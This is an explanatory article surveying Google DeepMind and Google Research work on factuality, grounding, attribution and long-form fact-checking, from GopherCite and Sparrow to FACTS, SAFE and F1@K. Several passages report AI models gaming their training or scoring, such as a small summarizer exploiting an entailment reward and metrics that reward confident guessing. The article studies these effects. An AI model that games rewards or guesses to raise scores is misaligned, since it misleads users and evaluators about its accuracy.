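# Google DeepMind's research on factuality and grounding in language models

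## What factuality and grounding mean, and who studies them at Google

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Chatbots such as Google's Gemini run on these models. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call these confident falsehoods hallucinations, and groups inside Google have worked for years on ways to detect, count and reduce them.

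### Truth and faithfulness

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the subject into two problems: whether a model's statements are true, and whether its response is faithful to a document in the user's prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps this division. Both papers use "factuality" for the whole field, but it is clearer to reserve the word for the first problem. Factuality then means whether a statement is true, judged against the world or a reference answer. A response is grounded if the supplied source supports every claim in it, even if the source is wrong.

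A misprint in a source document can make a grounded answer false. George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. Suppose a user gives a model a short biography that misprints the year as 1986, then asks when the album appeared. The answer "1986" is grounded but false, while "1968" is true but ungrounded. A grounding test has to fail "1968", and FACTS Grounding (Google's test of faithfulness to a document) forbids outside knowledge even where it conflicts with the document. This strictness is useful to someone like a lawyer who wants a contract summarized and needs the terms of that contract, mistakes included.

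Models can be good at one task and poor at the other. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro score almost the same on grounding, at 69.9% and 69.0%. Closed-book questions, which a model must answer without documents or search, measure parametric knowledge, meaning what the model can recall from training. On these, Flash scores 30.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%.

The older terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" make a similar distinction. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call an error extrinsic if it conflicts with real-world knowledge and intrinsic if it contradicts the source text. Neither label fits a true detail that is missing from the source, but a grounding test must still reject it.

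### Why training produces fluent falsehoods

In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to give high probability to the words that come next in its training text. As Jacovi and colleagues note, this rewards plausible text, and truth only indirectly. Errors in the training data do some harm, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, showed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining pushes a model toward falsehoods even if the training text contains no errors.

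The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as its standard example. A model that has read many biographies learns that a date follows "was born on". If the text never gives a particular person's birthday, the model can't work it out from patterns in other biographies. Any date still looks like the right kind of continuation, but 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

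The proof links writing statements to sorting them. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random plausible errors. Use the model as a sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_IIV (for "is it valid") is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly. |V| is the number of possible valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays that the training text never reveals, sorting is close to random guessing, so err_IIV nears one half and err nears one.

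A related result links hallucination to facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely hallucinate on country capitals, which appear many times. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, which left out prompts and "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

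These bounds apply to a model just after pretraining, and later training can lower the hallucination rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. But most popular tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

Abstaining also loses correct answers, because a model cannot cleanly separate them from the ones it makes up. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time, with a confidence signal about as informative as published ones. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers.

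Language models can give false answers for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) models cases in which an association that is common in the training text overrides the answer that the prompt supports. A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the original passage up to the fact. Without intermediate reasoning, the same models could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts. Developers probably emphasize Wikipedia in training, so the 95–98% figure may not hold for obscure facts.

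### Why long answers are harder to check

A grader can compare the answer to a short factual question with a single reference answer. A long-form response, one of several sentences or paragraphs, may contain dozens of claims, and each needs its own check. In FACTS Grounding, a single ungrounded claim fails the whole response. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being grounded, a response with twenty claims would pass only about 67% of the time.

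Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* that two faithful passages can mislead in combination, for instance if a summary puts events in the wrong order. Checking claims one at a time can miss this. Even after practice, the study's trained raters needed an average of 264 seconds to judge a news summary and 73 seconds for a conversational answer. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the amount of source material, so the times reflect the length of the sources as well as the responses.

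### Attribution and entailment

Those raters were applying a test called Attributable to Identified Sources. A system produces a statement *s* and points to some passages *P*. The statement is attributable if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". For example, if a passage says that Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that the album came out in November 1968, a reader can accept that, according to the passage, he was 25 when it came out, although this takes a little arithmetic. In conversation a system might write only "he was 25 years old", so the definition first requires rewriting the sentence as a paraphrase that makes sense on its own.

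The raters first decided, without seeing the source, whether they could understand the output. Then they read the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the output. As a sanity check, Rashkin and colleagues trained one small model with access to the relevant passage and another without it. Of the answers that raters could understand, 87.9% were attributable for the model with the passage and 25.2% for the model without it.

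The test does not measure truth or the quality of the source, which need separate measures. Journalists' own highlights of their news articles passed only 54.1% of the time, while a system that copied sentences out of the articles reached 99.4%. The test counts any detail missing from the article's text as unsupported, so the journalists' highlights could fail even if their facts were right.

Human rating at this pace is expensive, so *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google Research, Tel Aviv University and Meta AI, looked for automatic substitutes. The most direct one uses a textual entailment model, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To check grounding, the model takes the source as the premise and the response as the hypothesis. Again, it doesn't matter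 whether either text is true. One source in the study reports that Phyllis Schlafly died aged 92, but the summary gives her age as 87, so the source does not entail the summary.

The study put 11 existing datasets into one format, with a yes-or-no human label for each text, and compared 12 automatic methods. It scored each method by the chance that it rates a consistent text above an inconsistent one, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect method scores 100. The entailment model averaged 81.5. Another method, which generates questions from the response, answers them from the source and compares the answers, averaged 80.7. Simple word overlap scored 63.8. Averaging the three best methods' ratings of each text gave 86.0, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

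All three methods did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens (roughly, words), and they missed subtle errors. For example, none caught the mistake in a response that called "philately" a French word, when the source described it as the English version of a French word. Of 80 examples that all three methods appeared to get wrong, 35 turned out to have been mislabeled by human annotators.

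### Judge models and how to score them

Later Google tests use a judge model, a language model prompted to grade another model's response. According to Jacovi and colleagues, specialized classifiers are unsuitable because they either accept only short inputs or cannot do the reasoning, and documents in FACTS Grounding run to 32,000 tokens. Another reason is the number of responses to grade. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade about 4.5 million responses, which would have taken human graders 12,500 hours even at ten seconds each.

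One prompt in the FACTS Grounding paper still uses the older idea, requiring the judge to label each sentence of a response by whether the source entails it. The sample source states that apples are red and bananas are yellow. "Apples are red" is therefore supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, a sentence about bananas being cheaper is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support.

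A judge can be wrong, so researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. Plain accuracy is a poor guide when most responses are good. Jacovi and colleagues tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as a judge with several prompts. The percentages they published for one of those prompts correspond to these counts (406 responses in all, although the paper gives the total as 402):

| Human label | Judge passed it | Judge rejected it |
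|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 339 | 5 |
| Ungrounded | 61 | 1 |

The judge agrees with the humans on 340 of 406 responses, an accuracy of 83.7%, slightly below the 84.7% it would get by passing every response. It passed 61 of the 62 ungrounded responses, a false acceptance rate of 98.4%.

Precision and recall show the failure. Precision is the share of the judge's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases deserving that label that the judge finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

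- For "grounded", precision is 339/400, or 84.8%, and recall is 339/344, or 98.5%. F1 is 91.1%.
- For "ungrounded", precision is 1/6, or 16.7%, and recall is 1/62, or 1.6%. F1 is 2.9%.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, here 47.0%. It counts the rare label as much as the common one, so a judge cannot score well by labeling every response as grounded. The team chose a different prompt. With it, GPT-4o had a lower accuracy, 80.5%, but a macro-F1 of 69.7%, because it caught 42 of the 62 ungrounded responses.

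### Who does the work, and when

Researchers from four parts of Google co-wrote the FACTS papers. Google DeepMind is the company's main AI laboratory and develops Gemini. Google Research, a separate division, produced the attribution framework and contributed to *TRUE*. Google Cloud sells computing and AI services to businesses. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, hosts the FACTS leaderboard and runs its evaluations. Gemini models compete on the leaderboard, so Google is evaluating its own models on a benchmark it helped create and hosts.

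The main cases, in order of date:

- **2022:** DeepMind, as the laboratory was then named, publishes GopherCite, a model trained to back its answers with quotations.
- **March 2024:** Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere release SAFE, which checks long answers claim by claim with web search.
- **May 2024:** Google begins showing AI Overviews, short AI-written answers, above search results in the United States.
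- **December 17, 2024:** Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) introduces the document-based test.
- **2025:** Google DeepMind and Google Research publish SimpleQA Verified. Google DeepMind's *Evals*, a catalog of the laboratory's tests, describes it as a 1,000-prompt benchmark for short answers from parametric knowledge.
- **December 9, 2025:** Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) launches a wider set of tests, which adds closed-book questions, web search and images to grounding.
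- **October 2026:** Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers one of the newest Gemini models.
- **November 2026:** Google reveals Gemini 4 Carbon. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reports benchmark claims that it is the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, though hallucination rates have several rival definitions.

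## Training models to cite evidence and admit ignorance

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at DeepMind and Google Research tried several ways to make language models state fewer falsehoods. They trained models to quote sources, rewarded them for keeping to a document, taught them to say "I don't know", and built software that corrects an answer after a model has written it. Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, but Google pursued several of the same aims when it trained Gemini.

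### Quoting evidence from the web

GopherCite, which DeepMind announced in March 2022, answers a question and backs the answer with a quotation from a web page. A user can check a short quotation much faster than a whole page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which is built from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

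The system works in four steps:

1. It sends the question, unchanged, to Google Search and collects the top pages.
2. Gopher writes up to 64 candidate answers, reading as much as it can of a single page for each one.
3. Each candidate contains a claim, the page's title and a quotation. While Gopher writes the quotation, the software allows only text that matches the page, so the quotation is always verbatim.
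4. A smaller model, the reward model, scores the candidates, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

The reward model learned from human raters, who compared 33,242 pairs of answers. Raters marked an answer plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they picked the better answer. The reward model predicts these judgments from the question, the answer and the quotation, without the rest of the page.

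DeepMind trained Gopher itself in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the desired output. No good examples existed, so the researchers prompted Gopher with a few samples, collected tens of thousands of its answers, and kept about 5,000 that raters approved. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model trained this way can end up repeating a single high-scoring answer, so the researchers added a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned model.

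Raters then judged answers to short factual questions from Natural Questions, a Google dataset, and to requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". These are the shares of answers that they found both plausible and supported:

| | Short questions (115) | Explanations (121) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 50.4% | 46.3% |
| Best-scoring of many candidates | 80.0% | 66.9% |
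| Best-scoring, declining about 30% of questions | over 90% | over 80% |

The system returns "I don't know" when its best candidate answer has a reward score below a threshold. This score was better for choosing which questions to skip than the probability Gopher gave to its own answer. On the short questions, human annotators' reference answers reached 83.5%. The annotators answered every question, so this figure is comparable with the system's 80.0% on all questions, not with the 90% it reached when it could decline.

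Reinforcement learning did not always help. On the short questions, it raised the quality of a single answer from 50.4% to 60.9%. But when the reward model selected from 64 candidates, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.8%, below the 80.0% of the model that had only been fine-tuned. Menick and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning made the candidates more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from. Another possible reason is that the reinforcement learning stage used more explanation questions than short ones. With only 115 test questions, the gap could also be due to chance.

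A supported answer can still be false, as the team showed with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Plain Gopher, which gave no quotations, was truthful and informative 21.2% of the time. On truthfulness alone, GopherCite scored 22.4% and plain Gopher 31.0%. One likely reason is that GopherCite almost always gave a definite answer, whereas a vague reply can count as truthful.

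When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a supporting quotation encourages this kind of error. Hardly anyone writes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model has little to quote in support of the true answer. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because many pages debunk the myth that we use 10% of it. A single quotation also can't establish a negative, such as that no US president was an AI researcher, and it can come from an unreliable page or from one study that others failed to replicate.

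### Deciding when to search

GopherCite searched the web for every question and could not handle follow-ups. DeepMind's next system, the chatbot Sparrow, writes its own search queries and decides in each turn whether it needs evidence, as it would for "What is the radius of Earth?" but not for "How are you?" *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, which is based on Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size.

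During Sparrow's training, raters chose among four replies to the same conversation. The model wrote two without searching and two after searching and reading a result. The raters' choices trained the reward model to judge which replies were good and when evidence improved a reply. When answering users, Sparrow drafts eight replies, four without search results and four that each draw on a passage from them. It then shows the reply with the best combined score for quality and for following a set of rules, such as not offering financial advice.

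When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 61% for an untrained version that always searched. Sparrow's choice of whether to give evidence matched raters' judgments in about 90% of cases. On GopherCite's own explanation questions, the two systems scored similarly, with 54% for Sparrow and 59% for GopherCite, each with a margin of error of more than seven points. Raters preferred Sparrow's answers in 63% of direct comparisons.

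The 78% figure doesn't measure how often Sparrow was right, so some of the researchers checked the claims in 100 conversations against outside sources. They rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. The test was small, the people running it had built the system, and the questions were not chosen to be difficult.

Sparrow's training also had side effects. The model continued to break its rule against medical advice when people tried to provoke it into doing so, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that one reason is that the web contains convincing support for bad answers. They also tested for social bias with ambiguous questions, to which the right reply is "I don't know". Although training on human preferences had improved Sparrow's use of evidence, the reinforcement learning appeared to make the model less likely to give that reply and more likely to fall back on a stereotype.

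### Correcting an answer after it is written

A different approach repairs text without training the model that wrote it. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) used PaLM, a large Google model, to research and revise passages written by other models or by PaLM itself. PaLM learned each step from a few examples in its prompt.

One of those examples is a passage claiming that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. RARR handles such a passage as follows:

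1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the passage that needs checking, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?"
2. For each question, Google Search returns five web pages, and a ranking model picks the most relevant four-sentence extract.
3. PaLM works out which answer the passage implies and which answer the extract implies. Here they are 45 minutes and two hours.
4. If the two disagree, PaLM changes the passage as little as possible, in this case replacing "45 minutes" with "2 hours". The software rejects any edit that alters too much.
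5. The user receives the revised passage with up to five extracts as evidence.

An editor could reach perfect attribution by replacing the passage with text copied from a web page. Gao and colleagues therefore measured both the average share of sentences that the evidence fully supports and whether the revision keeps the passage's original intent. They compared RARR with EFEC, an earlier editing model trained on Wikipedia, and gave both the same evidence.

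| Passages | Supported before | After RARR | After EFEC | Intent kept by RARR | Intent kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's factual answers | 35.4% | 43.4% | 48.3% | 90.0% | 16.0% |
| PaLM's chains of reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 51.7% | 92.6% | 6.0% |
| Replies by LaMDA, a Google chatbot model | 13.2% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 95.6% | 39.7% |

EFEC's higher support scores came largely from cutting passages down to one sentence, which is easier to support than several. RARR kept the content, but even after its revisions more than half of the sentences lacked full support. Some of these sentences, such as "Video games require electricity", hardly need support. Others were hallucinations that RARR left in place because it tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence for it. Much better results were possible. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand, they made them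 fully attributable while keeping 88% of the text.

RARR made mistakes in both research and revision. It changed the network of a 1980s television drama from NBC to MeTV because it found a page advertising reruns. In another passage, it corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but left in the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. The wording of a search also affected what it found. Searching with a sentence that said California grows the most peaches returned an article making the same claim, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article naming South Carolina. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) still used RARR as a baseline.

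### Rewarding summaries that follow the source

A model writing a summary already has its source and only has to keep to it, without the added difficulty of searching for good evidence. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) asked whether an entailment model could replace human raters in reinforcement learning. They used the entailment model from the *TRUE* study to compute the reward.

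They began with a model trained on one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The data came from treating each article's opening sentence as a summary of the rest, although opening sentences often contain details that the rest doesn't repeat. Earlier research had found that only about 20% of these "summaries" followed from their articles, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. The reward for a new summary was

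r = (1 − α) × log P(entailed) + α × log(p₀ / p)

P(entailed) is the entailment model's probability that the article implies the summary. The second term compares p, the summary's probability under the model being trained, with p₀, its probability under the original summarizer. It penalizes summaries that are unlikely under the original summarizer, which keeps the new model from losing its ability to summarize. A smaller α weakens this penalty, so training puts more weight on entailment.

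Human raters judged summaries of 100 articles. The share they rated fully attributable to the article rose from 27.3% to 56.6% with α at 0.1, but only to 39.0% with α at 0.2. Removing the unsupported examples from the training data, a much simpler remedy, gave 31.3%.

The summaries also became less detailed, and their average length fell from about 22 words to 18. Roit and colleagues inspected 60 cases in which the entailment verdict changed during training with α at 0.2, almost always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail. For example, people "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became people who "have been arrested". In 13 it had replaced something specific with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. The smallest model in the study, with 220 million parameters, exploited the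 reward by writing summaries about half as long as the originals.

The largest model's summaries were shorter, but the share that raters judged to contain the important information rose from 61.6% to 78.0%, which suggests that most of the missing detail was minor. The study did not test whether the summaries also became less varied, as Menick and colleagues suspected had happened with GopherCite's answers.

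Training against an automatic judge also leaves in errors that the judge misses. The entailment model passed 94.7% of the new summaries, far more than the human raters did. A common error was adding a small detail, such as a name or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. O'Malley had been an ambassador, so the statement may have matched something the entailment model learned in training. Roit and colleagues suspect that conflicts between such learned knowledge and the article explain some of the errors. The reward was also a single number for the whole summary, whereas a reward based on checking each claim could show which part was wrong.

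### When training on new facts causes errors

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model to teach it missing facts can make it worse at recalling facts it already has.

The researchers first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, could already recall. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of example questions, and for each set they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which was the case for about 36% of the facts in the dataset. The known facts ranged from those the model always gave as its most likely answer to those that appeared only in the random samples.

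The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested them on other closed-book questions. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on the test peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when a model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned the rest. A linear equation described the pattern well:

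accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If newly learned unknown facts make up a tenth of the training set, accuracy drops by about 0.8 percentage points. These models answered every question, so each lost correct answer became a wrong one.

The damage was greatest when the training set contained only unknown facts. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Training could also hurt answers on unrelated subjects. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming who founded a company. The researchers attribute this to the model learning a general habit of producing answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support.

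The researchers tested three remedies. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did removing the unknown facts from the training data. The third remedy kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". With a training set that was half unknown facts, this raised accuracy on the questions the model attempted from 43.0% to 61.8% at the early stopping point, and accuracy no longer fell with further training. But the model now attempted only 58.7% of questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

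Fine-tuning only on the best-known facts gave lower accuracy (40.5%) than fine-tuning on facts that the model recalled some of the time (43.6%), apparently because the latter trained the model to retrieve its less certain knowledge. All of these results come from tests of one model on short questions. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied the same lesson to its Llama 3 models by keeping fine-tuning examples in line with what the models had learned in pretraining. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) addresses the same problem.

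### Factuality training in Gemini

Google brought these aims together in its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023), the models' technical report, describes an extra stage of training for factuality with three goals: accurate closed-book answers, faithfulness to a given source, and hedging when a question has no good answer. It compares Gemini Pro with and without this training:

| Measure | Before | After |
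|---|---|---|
| Closed-book responses containing an inaccuracy | 6.7% | about half as many |
| Attribution to the given source | 40.2% | about 60% |
| Hedging on prompts that call for it | 0% | about 70% |

The change in hedging is the most striking, since the model had never hedged correctly on these prompts before. But a model that declined every question would score 100% on this measure, so readers also need to know how often the trained model declined questions it could have answered, which the table doesn't show. The inaccuracy rate covers only responses to Google's own set of prompts, so it can't be compared with error rates on harder public tests.

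According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), work on Gemini 1.5 concentrated on world knowledge and faithfulness to text in the prompt. Gemini 2.0 was the first family that Google trained to call tools such as Google Search directly, write precise queries, and combine fresh information with its sources. Sparrow had used search in much the same way in 2022.

### Reasoning and honest uncertainty

By 2026 many models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, found that this helps even with questions that need no working out, such as where a person was born. Models reach correct answers that they would almost never reach otherwise. One reason is that a model recalls related facts as it reasons, and these help it recall the one it needs. If it invents a related fact, however, the final answer is more likely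 to be wrong. Favoring reasoning whose factual statements are all true improved accuracy.

Calderon and colleagues found a matching pattern in models designed to reason. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, but at most 20% of those it had not stored. The gap suggests that reasoning mostly retrieves existing knowledge. It requires the model to generate much more text for each answer, though.

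Better recall gives a model more correct answers but doesn't help it identify which of its remaining answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues at Google Research and Tel Aviv University argue that most progress on factual questions has come from expanding models' knowledge, and little from improving their ability to recognize what they don't know. They cite studies in which extended reasoning made models hallucinate more and abstain less. This is compatible with the gains in recall, because a model that reasons longer and abstains less can produce more correct answers and also more wrong ones.

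Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. But if a model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. That decision requires discrimination, which the researchers measure as the chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. Published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. With a score of 0.85, the group's simulated model would still have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers to reach a 5% error rate. This loss became negligible only at a score of 0.95.

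Training a model to admit its errors runs into the same limit. Yona and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules but not to hallucinations. Their explanation is that a model cannot report an error if it has no internal sign of having made one. GopherCite's reward model could compare each answer with a quotation, so it did not have to rely on the answering model's confidence alone.

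The group proposes that models answer and say how sure they are, which it calls faithful uncertainty. A model should express doubt if it would give conflicting answers to a repeated question, and can speak plainly if it would give the same answer each time. This is easier than knowing the truth, because the model only has to report its own consistency. Attaching a warning to every answer would not count, since users couldn't tell from it which answers the model was unsure of. A model could also use its consistency to decide when to search, and the researchers say that current search agents often search when they don't need to.

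The paper is mainly a research agenda. Yona and colleagues describe current models as poor at conveying their uncertainty, though they point to early progress through prompting, fine-tuning and signals from inside the model. They also redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by hedging its mistakes, even if it made as many as before. Faithful uncertainty also doesn't catch errors that a model makes consistently. A model that gives the same wrong date every time would state it without a hedge and still be faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only further gains in knowledge will remove them.

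## Checking long answers claim by claim with web search

GopherCite's raters judged short answers that each came with a quotation, but a page-long answer may contain fifty claims and no citations. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere released the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) in March 2024 to score such answers automatically. SAFE splits an answer into atomic claims, short statements that can be checked one at a time, and looks up each one with Google Search. The researchers also released LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, and F1@K, a score that combines accuracy with the amount of information in an answer.

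### Checking biographies against Wikipedia

SAFE builds on FActScore, an earlier method by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and measured the share of the biographies' claims that Wikipedia supports. They scored individual claims rather than whole sentences because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

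Human annotators first checked the biographies, at a cost of about $4 each. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people described became more obscure. The researchers then automated the checking with a language model that reads Wikipedia passages, and the automatic scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. Average scores can match this closely even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

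FActScore assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. FActScore measures only precision, the share of a model's claims that the source supports. It excludes questions that the model declines to answer, and a model that writes three safe sentences can score higher than one that writes a full page.

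Checking against a single Wikipedia page causes errors too. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this but Flaherty's page does not, so FActScore marks the claim as unsupported. If the claim says only "the film", the checker can't identify which film to look up. SAFE deals with both problems by rewriting each claim and then searching the web.

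### SAFE step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about *Wonderwall Music* and gets this answer:

> George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in 1968. He recorded part of it in Bombay, and it reached number one in Britain. He drank ginger tea during the sessions. Bombay is now called Mumbai.

SAFE uses a language model for every step except the search itself:

1. The model splits the answer into atomic claims, here six of them.
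2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone. "He recorded part of it in Bombay" becomes "George Harrison recorded part of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay".
3. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, reads the results and writes another query, five times by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

The outcome might look like this:

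| Claim after rewriting | Relevant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Wonderwall Music* was George Harrison's first solo album | Yes | Supported |
| *Wonderwall Music* came out in 1968 | Yes | Supported |
| George Harrison recorded part of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay | Yes | Supported |
| *Wonderwall Music* reached number one in Britain | Yes | Not supported |
| George Harrison drank ginger tea during the *Wonderwall Music* sessions | Yes | Not supported |
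| Bombay is now called Mumbai | No | None |

Three of the five relevant claims are supported, so precision is 60%. The claim about the British chart is false. The claim about the tea could well be true, but SAFE gives it the same verdict if no web page mentions it. The last claim is true and easy to check, but it doesn't affect the score.

The repeated searches make SAFE slow. Zhao and colleagues measured 28.7 minutes and $0.49 per answer when the steps ran one after another. The $0.49 is still much less than the $4 that human checking cost for FActScore. Later systems save money by searching less. For example, *EAVer* (2026) describes a checker that groups related claims, skips the search when its confidence is high and stores evidence to use again.

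### LongFact and the choice of K

LongFact contains 2,280 questions on 38 topics, according to Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) in *Beyond Precision*. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the questions, each of which asks about a particular concept or object, such as the Hendra virus, and calls for an answer of several paragraphs. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) counted 2.24 checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to LongFact questions, compared with 0.92 in its answers to prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. A good result on LongFact therefore may not carry over to everyday use, where advice and opinion make up more of the text.

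F1@K adds recall to precision, so that a model can't get a high score by writing very little. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported claims, then

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K is the F1 score calculated from these two figures.

K is the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full recall. Nobody has a complete list of the facts that a good answer should contain, so the evaluator has to choose K, and this choice can decide which of two answers wins. Compare a long answer that contains some errors with a short one that contains none:

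| K | 40 supported, 10 unsupported | 20 supported, 0 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The short answer wins if K is below 25, and the long one wins if K is above 25.

F1@K can also reward guessing. As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K). An extra claim adds one to the denominator whether or not it is supported, so it raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At K = 60, the long answer in the table scores 0.73, so adding any claim with a better than 36% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. A model could therefore improve its score by adding claims that are more likely wrong than right. Kalai and colleagues criticized short-answer tests for a similar incentive.

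Extra claims tend to be less reliable. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. To test whether early mistakes lead to later ones, they put an error into the opening sentence and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between topics, which suggests it was running out of facts it knew well. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, also found more unsupported claims in later sentences, across several models including Gemini 1.5 Pro.

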